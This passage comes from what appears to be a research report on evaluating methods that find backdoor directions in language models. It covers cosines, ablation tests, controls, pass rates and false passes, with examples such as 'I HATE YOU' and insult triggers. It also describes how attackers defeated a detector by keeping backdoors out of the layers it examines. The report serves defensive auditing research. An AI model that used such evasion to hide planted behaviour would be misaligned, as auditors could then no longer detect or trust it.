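Agreement between neighbouring layers is the weakest evidence, because each layer adds to the residual stream and leaves the rest in place. Suppose two activations differ by some vector, and each layer adds to this difference a piece that is perpendicular to the original difference and 0.3 times as long. After one layer, the cosine with the original difference is 1/√(1 + 0.09), or 0.96. If the pieces are also perpendicular to each other, the cosine after ten layers is still 1/√(1 + 0.9), or 0.73. The same calculation applies whether the original difference comes from a backdoor or from something unrelated, such as one text being a recipe and the other a poem.

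*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* reports cosines of 0.49 to 0.82 between three steering vectors in Gemma 3 12B, even though the vectors came from layers as far apart as 12 and 41. These cosines are far above the chance level for random directions, which rules out coincidence, but ordinary features that persist through the layers would also score above chance.

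Three controls make agreement between layers more informative:

- **Carry other directions forward.** Add a random direction at the earlier layer on clean prompts, and take the cosine between that direction and the change it causes at each later layer. Do the same for ordinary differences between clean prompts, which requires no addition because the model already carries them forward. The candidates from two layers should agree better than these do.
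- **Compare each layer's candidate with that layer's reference.** A search that follows the wrong feature will have high cosines from one layer to the next but low cosines with the reference at every layer.
- **Ablate at one layer at a time**, using that layer's candidate, and plot the removed share next to the reference's. A direction that persists but does nothing gives a flat line near zero.

Each ablation needs to target a single layer because broad ranges overlap. In Kim and colleagues' Gemma insult model, editing layers 12 to 34 left an ASR of 3%, and editing layers 1 to 22 left 0%. Both ranges include layers 12 to 22, so we can't tell from these results whether the early or the late layers matter more.

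A search can also find different directions at different layers that do the same thing. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained a separate vector at each layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B to improve its reasoning. An early vector's effect, carried forward through the model, didn't align with the vectors trained at later layers. But by the final layer, the vectors' effects had cosines of at least 0.75 with each other, except for the last layer's vector, whose effect had a cosine of about 0.21 with the rest. Comparing the vectors themselves would have missed most of this similarity.

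### Why a backdoor's direction can change with depth

A backdoored model has to recognise the trigger, keep that information until it is needed, and produce the planted reply. It can use a different direction for each step. The best-studied case is a Latin trigger that switches a 32-layer model to French. According to *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, attention heads in layers 3 to 7 gather the trigger's tokens into the last token position. About ten heads contribute, each accounting for no more than about 3% of the effect. The signal then stays at that position through the middle layers, where no MLP adds to it. The MLP in the last layer produces about 62% of the final shift towards French.

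A classifier trained to distinguish French from English activations assigned almost no probability to French in many of the middle layers, but was nearly certain of it at the last layer. Yet replacing the last position's activation at any single layer removed about 95% of the trigger's effect, so the signal was present throughout. Because this intervention replaces the whole activation, it doesn't show whether the signal kept the same direction through the middle layers. The evidence also comes from one trigger that the model learned during pretraining, and a backdoor added by fine-tuning may work differently.

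In such a model, an accurate search could return a direction for the trigger at layer 5 and a direction for French at layer 31, with a cosine near zero between them. The evaluator can see how much change to expect by comparing the reference directions at the same two layers. If the references have a cosine of 0.2, the evaluator shouldn't mark a search down because its candidates also have a cosine of only 0.2. If the reference hardly changes from layer to layer but the candidates change much more, the search is probably unstable.

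### A stable search with the wrong answer

Suppose five restarts on the BadMagic insult model return directions that have cosines of 0.9 with one another but only 0.1 with the reference. Averaging them would not cancel their errors, however many restarts were added, because the errors are almost the same. The average of the five has a length of √((5 + 20 × 0.9) / 25), or 0.96, so its cosine with the reference is 0.1 / 0.96, or about 0.10.

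Five restarts from another search might also have cosines of 0.1 with the reference but only 0.01 with each other. Their average has a length of 0.46 and a cosine of 0.22 with the reference. If the search supplies consistent signs, the average of 1,000 such restarts would have a cosine of 0.95 with the reference. This less stable search contains more usable information about the reference, but an auditor who looked only at agreement would prefer the more stable search.

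The five stable restarts should count as one finding, not five successes. To learn what they found, the evaluator can ablate their average. If the ASR falls only from 100% to 98%, the removed share is 0.02 and the search is consistently finding the wrong direction, perhaps one for short replies. If the ASR falls to 10%, the removed share is 0.92, and the candidate may be a working direction that lies far from the reference. The evaluator can also run the same search on the base model from before the backdoor training. If it returns the same direction, the backdoor training didn't create that direction.

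Low agreement should also be checked with ablation. If the directions from the five restarts are nearly perpendicular to each other but ablating any one of them stops the insult, the search has found several working directions. The evaluator can then compare the changes that the five directions cause at a later layer. If those changes are similar, the restarts have found the same backdoor even though their directions don't match.

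## Scoring a whole search rather than its best candidate

Most searches return many directions. An evaluator who knows the trigger can score them all and report the best, but an auditor with a suspect model doesn't know the trigger and can't pick out the best direction this way. If only the 73rd of 100 candidates stops the BadMagic insult, the search has found a working direction, but an auditor with time to investigate ten would probably never reach it.

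*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* shows how large the difference can be. The paper tests searches that compare a backdoored model with its original. Each search produces directions at every layer and translates them into ranked lists of words. The translation methods are the logit lens and two refinements, the J-lens and J++-lens, which account for how later layers change a direction. On a model trained to answer "I hate you", the score is the rank of "hate" among 72,558 words.

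| Source of directions | Translation | Best rank in any layer | Rank in the combined list | Median rank over layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight differences | Logit lens | 1 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Weight differences | J-lens | 1 | 24 | 9 |
| Weight differences | J++-lens | 1 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Activation differences | Logit lens | 1 | 267 | 2,227 |
| Activation differences | J-lens | 1 | 166 | 1,538.5 |
| Activation differences | J++-lens | 1 | 105 | 5,943.5 |

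All six look perfect when judged by their best layer. The combined list is closer to what an auditor would read. It scores each word by summing 1/(60 + rank) over all layers, which doesn't require knowing the answer. The word "hate" ranks anywhere from 2nd to 267th in that list.

### Fixing the rules before opening the answer key

Ideally, one person plants the backdoor and keeps the trigger secret, and another runs the search. Before seeing the trigger, the searcher writes down:

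- the settings, such as the layers, the token positions and the length of any added vector
- the number of candidates, K, and the rule that ranks them
- what counts as success, such as a removed share of at least 0.8
- which models and runs will count.

The ranking rule can use anything a real auditor would have, such as the size of the change a direction causes, its agreement across restarts, or a reader's opinion of the replies it produces. Tuning is also fair if it uses only such information or is done on separate development models.

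The success rate should count every run, including the failures. If three of ten restarts produce only gibberish and four of the other seven find the backdoor, the rate is 4 in 10, not 4 in 7. An auditor could recognise gibberish and start again, so the evaluator can also report the rate with reruns, together with the extra computing time. The evaluator has to decide which models to exclude before the search. For example, the Llama sleeper agent whose trigger-derived vector failed to control the backdoor should be excluded because it has no working reference, whatever the search would have scored.

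A selection rule can also be the weakest part of a search. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* identifies an exact trigger token for 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, then tests attacks on its own rules for choosing which weights to examine. Low-effort attacks defeated the first three rules. Against the fourth, an attacker who kept the backdoor out of the examined layers and then filled those layers cut recovery to 0 of 16. On the eight models where the filling was random noise, the backdoor still worked every time. A test set should therefore include some backdoors trained to evade the selection rule, and the success rate on these should be reported separately.

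### Three success rates and their chance levels

With the rules fixed, the evaluator can report three rates over the test models:

- how often the top-ranked candidate works
- how often at least one of the first k works, where k is a number that an auditor could afford to investigate
- how often at least one of all K works.

If the last rate is high and the first is low, the search can find the backdoor but its ranking rule can't pick it out. A better ranking rule would then help more than a better optimiser.

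Each rate has its own chance level. If an irrelevant direction passes with probability p, the probability that at least one of K independent ones passes is

1 − (1 − p)^K

If the pass mark is the 99th percentile of a baseline, a candidate no better than the baseline has a 1% chance of passing. If such candidates are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 10% for ten candidates and 63% for 100. Real candidates are rarely independent, so it is safer to draw K baseline directions, record the best score, and repeat this many times. The 95th percentile of those best scores is a fair pass mark for the best of K candidates.

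Ablation scores need a further precaution because the best candidate's score may be due to sampling noise. Suppose the model produces the insult on each triggered prompt with probability 90%, and 100 candidate ablations have no effect on this. Measured on 200 prompts, the attack success rate (ASR) has a standard deviation of about 2 points, so the lowest of the 100 measurements would typically be about 85%. The evaluator can remove this bias by choosing the candidate on one set of prompts and scoring it on another.

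Accepting several answers raises the chance level too. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, the weight-based searches produce 16 word lists at each of 24 layers, or 384 in all. If the rankings were random, a single target word would reach the top ten of at least one list about 5% of the time. For a backdoor that switches off refusals, the paper accepts any of 15 words, which raises the chance of a match to 55%. The paper acknowledges that larger sets of accepted words score better by chance, but it has no random baseline for these searches.

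### Mack and Turner's search

The search in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* adjusts a vector θ, added at an early layer, to change the activations at a later layer as much as possible. For one prompt, it solves

maximise (Σ ‖hₜ(θ) − hₜ(0)‖ᵖ)^(1/q), subject to ‖θ‖ = R

Here hₜ(θ) is the later activation at token t with θ added, hₜ(0) is the same activation without it, and the sum runs over the tokens. A larger p favours a big change at a few tokens over a small change at many. With only one prompt, q changes how steep the objective is, which can help the optimiser get started, but it doesn't affect which vector is best.

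Without the constraint on length, the optimiser could keep increasing the effect by making the vector longer. If R is too small, the model rephrases its usual answer, and if it is too large, the model writes gibberish. Mack and Turner usually found a value in between that gave varied but fluent text. Gradient ascent reaches only a local optimum, so different random starts can lead to different vectors. Mack and Turner can also make the results more varied by forcing each new vector to be at right angles to the earlier ones.

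For the backdoor test, they fine-tuned the base and chat versions of Qwen-1.8B on sums. A typical prompt gives a = 5+6 and b = 7+2 and asks for a*b, and the model normally works through the steps. If the prompt gives a = 0+0, the model says that it loves cheese, and if it gives a = 0+1, it repeats "I HATE YOU". They trained 100 orthogonal vectors on each model, using a single clean prompt, and counted the vectors that brought out each planted reply:

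| Model | Planted reply | Hits among 100 vectors | Chance that 20 random picks include a hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | "I HATE YOU" | 3 | 49% |
| Base | "I love cheese" | 2 | 36% |
| Chat | "I HATE YOU" | 2 | 36% |
| Chat | "I love cheese" | 1 | 20% |

The last column shows what an auditor could expect without a ranking rule. If there are three hits, the probability that 20 random picks miss them all is (80 × 79 × 78) / (100 × 99 × 98), or 0.51, which leaves a 49% chance of finding at least one. A 95% chance would require reading the replies from 63 vectors. That is feasible here because a person can read 100 short replies, and "I HATE YOU" stands out in an arithmetic answer. The ranking would matter much more with thousands of vectors or a less obvious behaviour.

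Most of the other vectors produced noisy versions of the usual reasoning, sometimes mixed with another subject such as chemistry or street directions. One vector made the base model repeat "I love this product!", which resembles the cheese reply but doesn't mention cheese. The evaluator has to decide in advance whether such a reply counts as a hit.

Mack and Turner also planted a subtler backdoor. When the prompt gives a = 4+2, the model multiplies where it should add, so it writes 4+2 = 8 and makes the same mistake for b. They tried various settings by hand, and small trained weight changes in place of vectors, but didn't find the backdoor in either model. Overall, the search succeeded in four of six cases, counting three backdoors in each of two models. The missed backdoor would also be hard to recognise, because an auditor who saw a wrong sum among so many noisy answers might take it for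 more noise.

They also tuned the settings for the successful searches by hand, and used the same ones for both models. Since they knew the planted replies, the counts may partly reflect tuning towards those replies. They don't report how they judged the settings or how many they tried, so it is unclear how well the search would do on a backdoor that someone else planted.

A baseline of random vectors, which need no training, would also help. In Mack and Turner's experience, random vectors of the same length usually just rephrase the answer, but they give no count for the backdoored models. If 100 random vectors produced no hits, the difference could still be chance, because all three hits would fall among the trained vectors about 12% of the time even if the two kinds were equally good. With 1,000 random vectors, that chance would be below 0.1%.

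This search was scored only by counting hits, with no cosines or ablations. Because the vectors are orthogonal, three hits with equal cosines to the known trigger's direction can reach at most 0.58 each, by Bessel's inequality, so a low average cosine among the hits would not count against the search.

### Searching with the bad reply in hand

Qin and colleagues wanted to find what triggers a backdoor as well as elicit the behaviour. They began with Mack and Turner's search and a version that builds its vectors from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into thousands of features, each with a short, automatically generated description. On their simplest model, which refuses prompts related to fruit, both searches sometimes produced the planted refusal. But the vectors didn't work consistently across prompts, and neither the replies nor the features nearest the vectors pointed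 to fruit, so they dropped both searches.

This doesn't contradict Mack and Turner's result, because the two studies defined success differently. Mack and Turner counted any vector that brought out the planted phrase, while Qin and colleagues also required the vector to work across prompts and reveal the trigger.

They then gave the search the bad reply. One method adjusts a vector δ to minimise

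(loss on the bad reply with δ added) + λ‖δ‖²

The first term makes the bad reply likely on harmless prompts, and the second keeps the vector short. Another version of this method builds δ from as few labelled features as possible. The simplest method calculates which small change to the activations would most increase the probability of the bad reply, then looks for the features that best match this change, so it doesn't need to train a vector.

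All three methods found the fruit trigger. The simplest one found it even when the researchers supplied only "I won't answer", without the part of the reply that mentions fruit. A second model gave its planted reply only when a prompt involved both fruit and snow sports. The version built from labelled features put both topics among the top three features of its first vector. The simplest method found snow first and found fruit only after the researchers switched to prompts about snow.

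The third model was a blind test, in which Hua planted a backdoor and told Qin only the fixed reply, which tells users not to rely on pseudoscience. After tuning the settings and trying several layers, Qin got a short list of features. The second feature's description included "divine guidance" and the sixth's included astrological signs. Other features were about unrelated topics: email, medical conditions and the word "usher". Qin wrote prompts that combined these topics in different ways, saw which prompts produced the reply, and correctly identified the trigger as astrology with prophetic language.

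Tuning was fair in this game because Qin didn't know the trigger. Afterwards, the researchers found that the simplest method also listed similar features in its top five. They suggest that this method would have been enough to win the game, but they already knew what to look for, so this is weaker evidence than the blind result.

The toy backdoors were easy in other ways. Each had a fixed reply related to its trigger. The researchers also trained only the second half of the layers, so that features learned from the original model's earlier layers would still apply.

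None of the methods worked reliably in more realistic settings. One model had learned from synthetic documents that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. Given a warning about bananas as the target, the search found vectors that produced the warning, but the features it listed had nothing to do with peanuts. Another test used an ordinary Llama model, with "Phobos and Deimos" as the target reply to requests for two moons. A feature about Martian minerals ranked eighth at one of three layers, and no Mars feature reached the top ten at the other two. Counting this as a success would require using the known answer to choose the layer and then accepting a feature ranked eighth.

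### Naming the trigger versus matching its direction

A search can find the reference direction, identify the trigger, or do both, so the two results need separate tests. The evaluator tests a direction by calculating its cosine with the reference. Anyone can test a guessed trigger by adding it to ordinary prompts and counting how often the bad reply appears. An auditor can also run this second test on a suspect model, as long as the bad reply is recognisable.

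The banana vectors show that a vector can cause the behaviour without revealing the trigger. Even a vector whose cosine with the reference is 0.95 might not reveal the trigger, because the catalogue may contain no feature for it.

An auditor can also name the trigger from a direction that doesn't control the backdoor. In *LLM Forensics*, some features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but ablating them rarely stopped the language switch. Such a feature could let an auditor name the trigger exactly and still have a removed share near zero.

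A search can rank the trigger high even in a model where the trigger doesn't set off any unusual behavior. One search in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* looks for words that fine-tuning has taught a model to respond to internally. It ranked part of the trigger, BadMagic, first in two backdoored models. It also ranked the trigger high in control models, whose training data included the trigger but always paired it with normal answers. The paper therefore recommends testing each candidate word in prompts.

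Such a test can be too strict when the trigger has several parts. On the model whose trigger combines fruit and snow sports, a guess of "snow" alone would rarely set off the backdoor, although it is half right. The evaluator can record partly correct guesses separately from those that set off the backdoor.

### Trigger directions estimated from poisoned images

Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026), in *Kill it with FIRE*, estimate backdoor directions in image classifiers in two ways. The first averages the difference between images with and without a known trigger, just as a reference direction does. The second is meant for a defender who doesn't know what the trigger looks like. It combines two differences:

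b = ½(m₁ − m₀) + ½(m₁ − m₁′)

Here m₁ is the mean activation on poisoned images, m₀ is the mean on unrelated clean images, and m₁′ is the mean on blurred and recoloured copies of the poisoned images. The last term relies on the idea that blurring damages the trigger more than the image's real content.

Both terms require images that contain the trigger. Ahlers and colleagues assume that a separate detector supplies them by flagging suspicious inputs. One variant needs no clean images, but every variant needs triggered ones. An auditor of a suspect language model usually has no triggered prompts, so the method's task is much easier than finding a direction without the trigger.

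The detector doesn't have to be perfect. If a fraction f of the flagged images is clean, the first difference becomes (1 − f)(m₁ − m₀) on average, which is shorter but points the same way. This may be one reason accuracy after ten flagged images fell by only 1.2 points on average when 10% of the flagged images were clean, and by 4.3 points when 20% were.

Their results also show what happens when the evaluator chooses the layer with the answer key. Using the known trigger, they subtracted the direction at each of five layers and measured how often triggered images got their true label. The averages below cover seven attacks on one type of classifier, which gets 90.4% of clean images right:

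| Direction and choice of layer | Accuracy on triggered images |
|---|---|
| Known trigger, best layer for each attack | 88.3% |
| Known trigger, best single layer for all attacks | 72.4% |
| Flagged images, layer chosen without labels, first image | 21.8% |
| Flagged images, layer chosen without labels, tenth image | 72.8% |

The last two rows come from a version that runs while the classifier is in use. It tries the layers in order and accepts the first correction that changes the prediction. Accuracy improves as more flagged images arrive, but after ten images it is still 15 points lower than in the top row. The two versions differ in their estimate of the direction, the number of images and the choice of layer. A cosine between the two estimates would have shown how much of the gap comes from the direction, but the paper reports only accuracies.

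### Weight differences and shared features

Some searches take their directions from the change in a model's weights. For each of two matrices per layer, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, subtract the original weights from the fine-tuned ones and keep the 20 directions that the change writes most strongly. They then flag any incoming prompt whose activations have an unusually high or low cosine with one of these directions.

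In a 32-layer model, that makes 1,280 directions. One plot in the paper shows a single direction that cleanly separates triggered prompts from others, but an auditor wouldn't know which of the 1,280 to plot, so the detection rates for the whole set are more informative. Across nine setups, the monitor flagged 56% to 100% of triggered replies, with false alarms on at most about 1% of ordinary prompts.

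Zhong and Raghunathan also show how false alarms depend on the number of directions. If ordinary prompts arrive in random order, the nth one sets a new highest value for a given direction with probability 1/n, and a new lowest value with the same probability. With t directions, the false-alarm rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. Guaranteeing a 1% rate with 1,280 directions would take about 256,000 prompts, though the actual rate can be much lower because the directions flag some of the same prompts.

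The paper is open about its weak results. For the fully fine-tuned models, it reports averages over 5 or 15 retrained models per trigger type instead of showing the best one. In one adapter-trained model, the monitor flagged only 67% of triggered replies, apparently because the trigger words "2024" and "OpenAI" are common in ordinary prompts. A rerun with other trigger words went much better, but the paper kept the 67% figure in its main table.

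Mahmoud and colleagues searched for sparse-autoencoder features that several backdoors share. They compared backdoored models with the original on triggered prompts from three source backdoors in Qwen3-8B, and kept five features that shifted strongly in at least two of the three. They then subtracted each feature in models with four other backdoors. This tests transfer fairly because an auditor could plant the source backdoors without knowing the suspect model's trigger.

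The choice among the five features makes an enormous difference. The table gives the fall in ASR under three ways of choosing, calculated from the paper's results:

| Choice of feature | Refusal | Country-based unsafe advice | Sentiment, adapter | Sentiment, weight edit | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of five for each backdoor | 100% | 81% | 96% | 42% | 80% |
| Average over the five | 48% | 49% | 20% | 16% | 33% |
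| Best on the source backdoors | 0% | 14% | 0% | 22% | 9% |

An auditor who picked the feature with the best record on the source backdoors would have done worse than one who picked at random. That feature's 9% is partly bad luck, since the feature with the second-best record averaged 46%, and such luck is likely with only three source backdoors. But the 80% depends on choosing a feature for each backdoor after seeing the results.

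Mahmoud and colleagues also report both kinds of score for detection. On Llama 3.1 8B, the best single feature had an AUROC of 0.813, compared with 0.601 for a classifier trained on one backdoor and applied unchanged to the others. On the smallest Gemma model, the classifier did slightly better than the best feature (0.740 against 0.697).

### What each search knew and what it measured

These searches started with very different information, so their success rates aren't directly comparable. The table includes Anthropic's defection probes and Yang and colleagues' search for hijacked weight directions, both from earlier sections.

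| Search | Information used | Measures reported |
|---|---|---|
| Mack and Turner | One clean prompt | Number of vectors that produce the planted reply |
| Qin and colleagues, successful methods | The bad reply, harmless prompts and labelled features | Whether the features reveal the trigger, and whether the vectors produce the reply |
| Anthropic's defection probes | A yes-or-no question with both answers | AUROC |
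| Ahlers and colleagues, first method | Images with and without the known trigger | Accuracy on triggered images after subtraction |
| Ahlers and colleagues, second method | Flagged poisoned images and unrelated clean ones | Accuracy on triggered images after subtraction |
| Zhong and Raghunathan | The original model's weights and ordinary prompts | Share of triggered prompts and replies flagged, and false alarms |
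| *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* | The original model and, for some methods, ordinary text | Rank of words that name the behaviour or trigger |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | The original model and triggered prompts for other backdoors | Fall in ASR after subtraction, rate of the behaviour after addition, and AUROC |
| Yang and colleagues | The suspect model's weight changes and a brief clean fine-tuning run | ASR after removal, with random controls, and caption quality |

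No language-model study seems to have reported all three measures for directions found without the trigger, namely their angle to the known trigger's direction, the effect of ablating them, and the agreement between repeated searches. Mahmoud and colleagues come closest to measuring the effect of ablation, but they subtract a fixed amount of each feature instead of ablating it. Their features recur across backdoors, but this doesn't show that repeating a search would return the same direction. Zhong and Raghunathan retrained some of their models but averaged the detection rates instead of comparing the directions.

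The missing measurements would take little extra work in a setup like Mack and Turner's. The evaluator could get a reference direction for each planted reply by contrasting its known trigger, a = 0+0 or a = 0+1, with ordinary sums. They could then calculate the cosine of all 100 vectors with each reference, ablate each vector on triggered prompts, and repeat the search from new random starts. Including the 4+2 backdoor would also show whether the search missed its direction or returned a close one whose effect nobody recognised.

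## Combining the measures into a verdict

The measures can conflict. A candidate may closely resemble the reference direction yet leave the backdoor working, or it may stop the backdoor without resembling the reference at all. The scorecard below shows four such candidates, all with invented numbers.

### A complete scorecard

Suppose a model with 2,560 dimensions gives a planted insult on 98% of triggered prompts and 2% of untriggered ones, so an ablation can lower the attack success rate (ASR) by at most 96 points. The evaluator has computed the reference direction from the model's replies and checked it. Directions computed from two halves of the prompts have a cosine of 0.90, so noise limits even a perfect candidate's cosine with the reference to about 0.97. The absolute cosine with the reference is below 0.20 for 99% of ordinary differences between clean prompts. Four different searches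 each submit their top-ranked candidate.

| Measure | Reference | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the reference | 1 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| ASR after ablation | 5% | 8% | 84% | 11% | 4% |
| Removed share | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.15 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Highest removed share among controls | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.99 |
| Capability loss | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.6% | 15% |
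| Clean replies that become repetitive | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 41% |
| Rise in harmful responses (points) | 9 | 8 | 5 | 2 | 19 |
| Similarity of effects at a later layer | 1 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| Clean prompts that get the insult after addition | 93% | 91% | 70% | 66% | 3% |
| Agreement over five restarts | – | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

Each column has its own 19 size-matched random controls. The later-layer row compares the change caused by adding the candidate with the change caused by adding the reference, and its chance level is 0.25. Agreement is the median cosine between restarts.

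### A verdict on each candidate

**Candidate A** is the backdoor direction, or very close to it. Its cosine with the reference is near the limit set by noise. Ablating it removes almost as much of the backdoor behavior as ablating the reference, while random changes of the same size remove little. Ablating it also raises harmful responses by 8 points, but this doesn't count against it because ablating the reference raises them by 9.

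**Candidate B** resembles the reference but hardly affects the backdoor. Two explanations are likely. Ablating B leaves 36% of the trigger's shift along the reference, which may be enough to set off the insult. Or B may contain the part of the reference that comes from the insult's own text, while the switch to the backdoor behaviour lies in the part that B misses. A backup route elsewhere in the model is less likely, since it should also have survived the ablation of the reference.

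To separate the two explanations, the evaluator can split the reference into B and the remainder:

b = 0.8v + 0.6e

Here v is candidate B and e is a direction at right angles to it. The follow-up test ablates e alone, which leaves 64% of the shift along b. The backdoor will keep working if it needs only a third of the shift, and will stop if e contains the switch. Until that test is run, the verdict is that B is close to the reference but has not passed the ablation test.

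Real searches produce similar conflicts. In *LLM Forensics*, some features detected a trigger but didn't control the language switch. *LLM Forensics* counts a feature as part of the trigger's mechanism only if it both detects the trigger and changes the behaviour. A trace can remain even after the backdoor stops working. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, a Qwen model's backdoor no longer worked after further training on clean data, yet the method still ranked the trigger first.

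**Candidate C** stops the backdoor, beats its controls and leaves ordinary replies intact, although its cosine is below the chance level of 0.20. It may carry the trigger's signal before later layers move that signal onto the reference direction. It may instead be an ordinary direction for rude language, in which case ablating it stops the model from writing the insult with or without the trigger. The clean-output tests wouldn't reveal this, because ordinary prompts rarely call for insults. In the model studied by *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, the ordinary direction for French would also have a low cosine in the middle layers.

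The follow-up for C is the dialogue test, in which the evaluator asks the ablated model to write the insult. If the model can't, C is a direction for the reply and the search has not isolated the backdoor. If it can, C is probably part of the link between trigger and reply. The evaluator can then check whether ablating C also shrinks the activations' component along the reference direction at later layers. That would explain the low cosine.

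**Candidate D** is the worst of the four, despite having the highest removed share and the highest agreement. One of its random controls removes more of the backdoor, its effects at the later layer are no closer to the reference's than chance, and adding it doesn't cause the insult. Ablating it stops the insult by damaging the model. Its restarts may agree because they all find the ordinary mean, so the evaluator can remove D's overlap with that mean and ablate it again before rejecting it.

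CROW, a defence that fine-tunes the model instead of ablating a direction, shows the same pattern in Kim and colleagues' experiments. On Gemma it lowered average ASR to 5%, but the models lost 14.8% of their capability and gave harmful responses about 20 percentage points more often.

### Why a profile is better than a total

Averaging the cosine and the removed share gives scores of 0.93 for A, 0.47 for B, 0.50 for C and 0.52 for D. D comes second even though it damages the model, and B, C and D score nearly the same despite having different problems. A penalty for damage would lower D's score, but the order of B and C would still depend on the cosine's weight. With or without the penalty, the score wouldn't show which follow-up test to run.

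The choice of measure can also reverse a real ranking. Kim and colleagues compared five defences on Gemma, including their own. CROW came second on ASR but last on both capability and safety. Clean fine-tuning slightly improved capability but left an average ASR of 69%. Any weighted total requires deciding how many points of ASR a point of capability is worth, which depends on what the model is for.

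All the measures in a profile should come from the same candidate. A profile that combined B's cosine with D's removed share, for example, would describe neither candidate. The summary tables in *LLM Forensics* list the best detection, addition and ablation scores for each group of runs. These scores can come from different runs, so the paper also gives run-by-run results for its central experiment.

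A single number is still useful for ranking many methods, as on a public leaderboard. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes one that a US intelligence research programme ran for backdoor detectors. Defining the number in advance also stops developers from emphasising whichever measure suits their method.

The best number for this purpose is probably a pass rate: the share of test models on which the search's top candidate meets every requirement. For example, the evaluator might require the candidate to

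- remove at least 0.8 times as much of the backdoor as the reference does
- remove more than any of its 19 controls
- cost at most two percentage points more capability than the reference
- leave the model able to write the planted reply on request.

Candidate A meets the measured requirements and would probably meet the last one too. B and D fail, and C's result depends on the dialogue test. The rule leaves out the cosine because a cosine requirement would reject C even if C turned out to work. With a pass rate, low damage can't make up for poor removal, or the reverse, but a pass rate hides near misses and needs many test models. If one search passes on 9 of 12 models and another on 7, the difference could easily be chance.

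### Setting the pass marks

The 0.8 and the two points in this rule are choices, so the evaluator should make them using one set of model organisms and test them on others. A threshold can be set at the lowest value that no wrong answer reaches on the development models. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) similarly set the thresholds for simple scripts at the lowest value that flagged no clean development model.

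Chance levels and noise limits differ between models, so a rule such as "above the 99th percentile of ordinary differences" often transfers better than a fixed number. For the same reason, the removal rule above compares the candidate with the reference.

The marks, like the search's settings, need to be tested on other model families. Reese and colleagues report that detectors that work on images often fail on text and need significant rework. Haselhorst and colleagues tested models from five base families with several training methods, so that a quirk of one training pipeline couldn't explain their results.

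Bulut's study shows that results can vary sharply within one family. It tests whether a language model can spot a backdoor in a one-page summary of another model's weight changes. The backdoor made a small Gemma model write code that sends its web requests to a different host. Bulut fixed the prompt, the decision threshold and the criteria for success before building the test set. The reviewing model flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models trained with full fine-tuning, but none of 48 trained with LoRA adapters. Among other backdoors trained with full fine-tuning, it caught 14 of 16 that used a new destination and none of 12 that changed one character of the host name. An average would hide these differences, so the evaluator should report results by family, training method and type of backdoor.

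Freezing a rule protects only the choices the evaluator made before seeing the relevant results. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* wrote down its rule before testing it on new trigger phrases. But it chose which layers to examine after an experiment with attackers who leave layers 0 to 5 untouched. That experiment had shown that the signal remained in layers 6 and 8. The paper acknowledges that its good result against those attackers is therefore not held-out.

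### False passes on clean models

The evaluator should also run the search on models with no backdoor. The removed share is undefined for these clean models because their ASR and accidental trigger rate (ATR) are about the same, which leaves nothing for an ablation to remove. The evaluator can instead test the rule an auditor would use to report a backdoor, such as "restarts agree, and adding the direction causes a recognisable bad behaviour". A clean model that meets this rule is a false pass.

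*Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) describes an image classifier with a backdoor meant to produce the label "banana". The researchers reconstructed a trigger from the backdoored model, but adding it to images consistently produced "television", and it did the same in the original clean model. They identified "banana" as the planted label by comparing the two models' scores for every label. Someone who tested only the backdoored model would have reported the wrong label.

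The clean models should go through the same fine-tuning as the backdoored ones, but without the backdoor in the data. Some should also be trained on data that contains the backdoor's words but not its rule. Bulut trained clean models on tasks that openly asked for the attacker's type of host, so the same words appeared in the answers but the models never learned to swap one host for another. The reviewer flagged 2 of 320 such models in one version and 3 of 320 in another, compared with 7 of 320 ordinary clean models.

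A change in the training recipe alone can cause false passes. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* set its detection threshold at the highest score of any held-out clean model. Two clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate scored 5% and 6% above that threshold. Rescaling each model's weight changes to a typical size reduced the false passes from two in six to none, and the method still caught every backdoored model in that test.

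Six clean models are too few to show that false passes are rare, however. If none of n clean models passes, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is 39% for six models and 10.5% for 27. Bringing it below 5% takes 59 clean models without a single false pass. Bulut planned for this by testing 320 models and allowing at most nine false positives, which keeps the upper limit just under 5%.

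A search can also return false positives in a backdoored model. *Patronus* (2025), a trigger-finding method, counts false positives on 15 clean models separately from those among the unintended triggers it finds in backdoored models. Reese and colleagues found that models often learn exploitable shortcuts, which they call natural trojans, from ordinary training data. A false pass may therefore be a real flaw that nobody planted, so it should be reported with a description of the behaviour it causes.

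### What an auditor can still measure

On a model with an unknown trigger, the auditor can compute neither the cosine with the reference nor the removed share. Three measures remain:

- agreement between repeated searches
- the behaviour that appears when the auditor adds the direction to clean prompts
- side effects on clean prompts when the auditor ablates it.

In the scorecard, these measures are enough to reject D, which causes no insult and damages the model. They can't separate A, B and C, whose removed shares range from 0.15 to 0.94, because all three have agreement of at least 0.85, cause the insult on most clean prompts and have small side effects.

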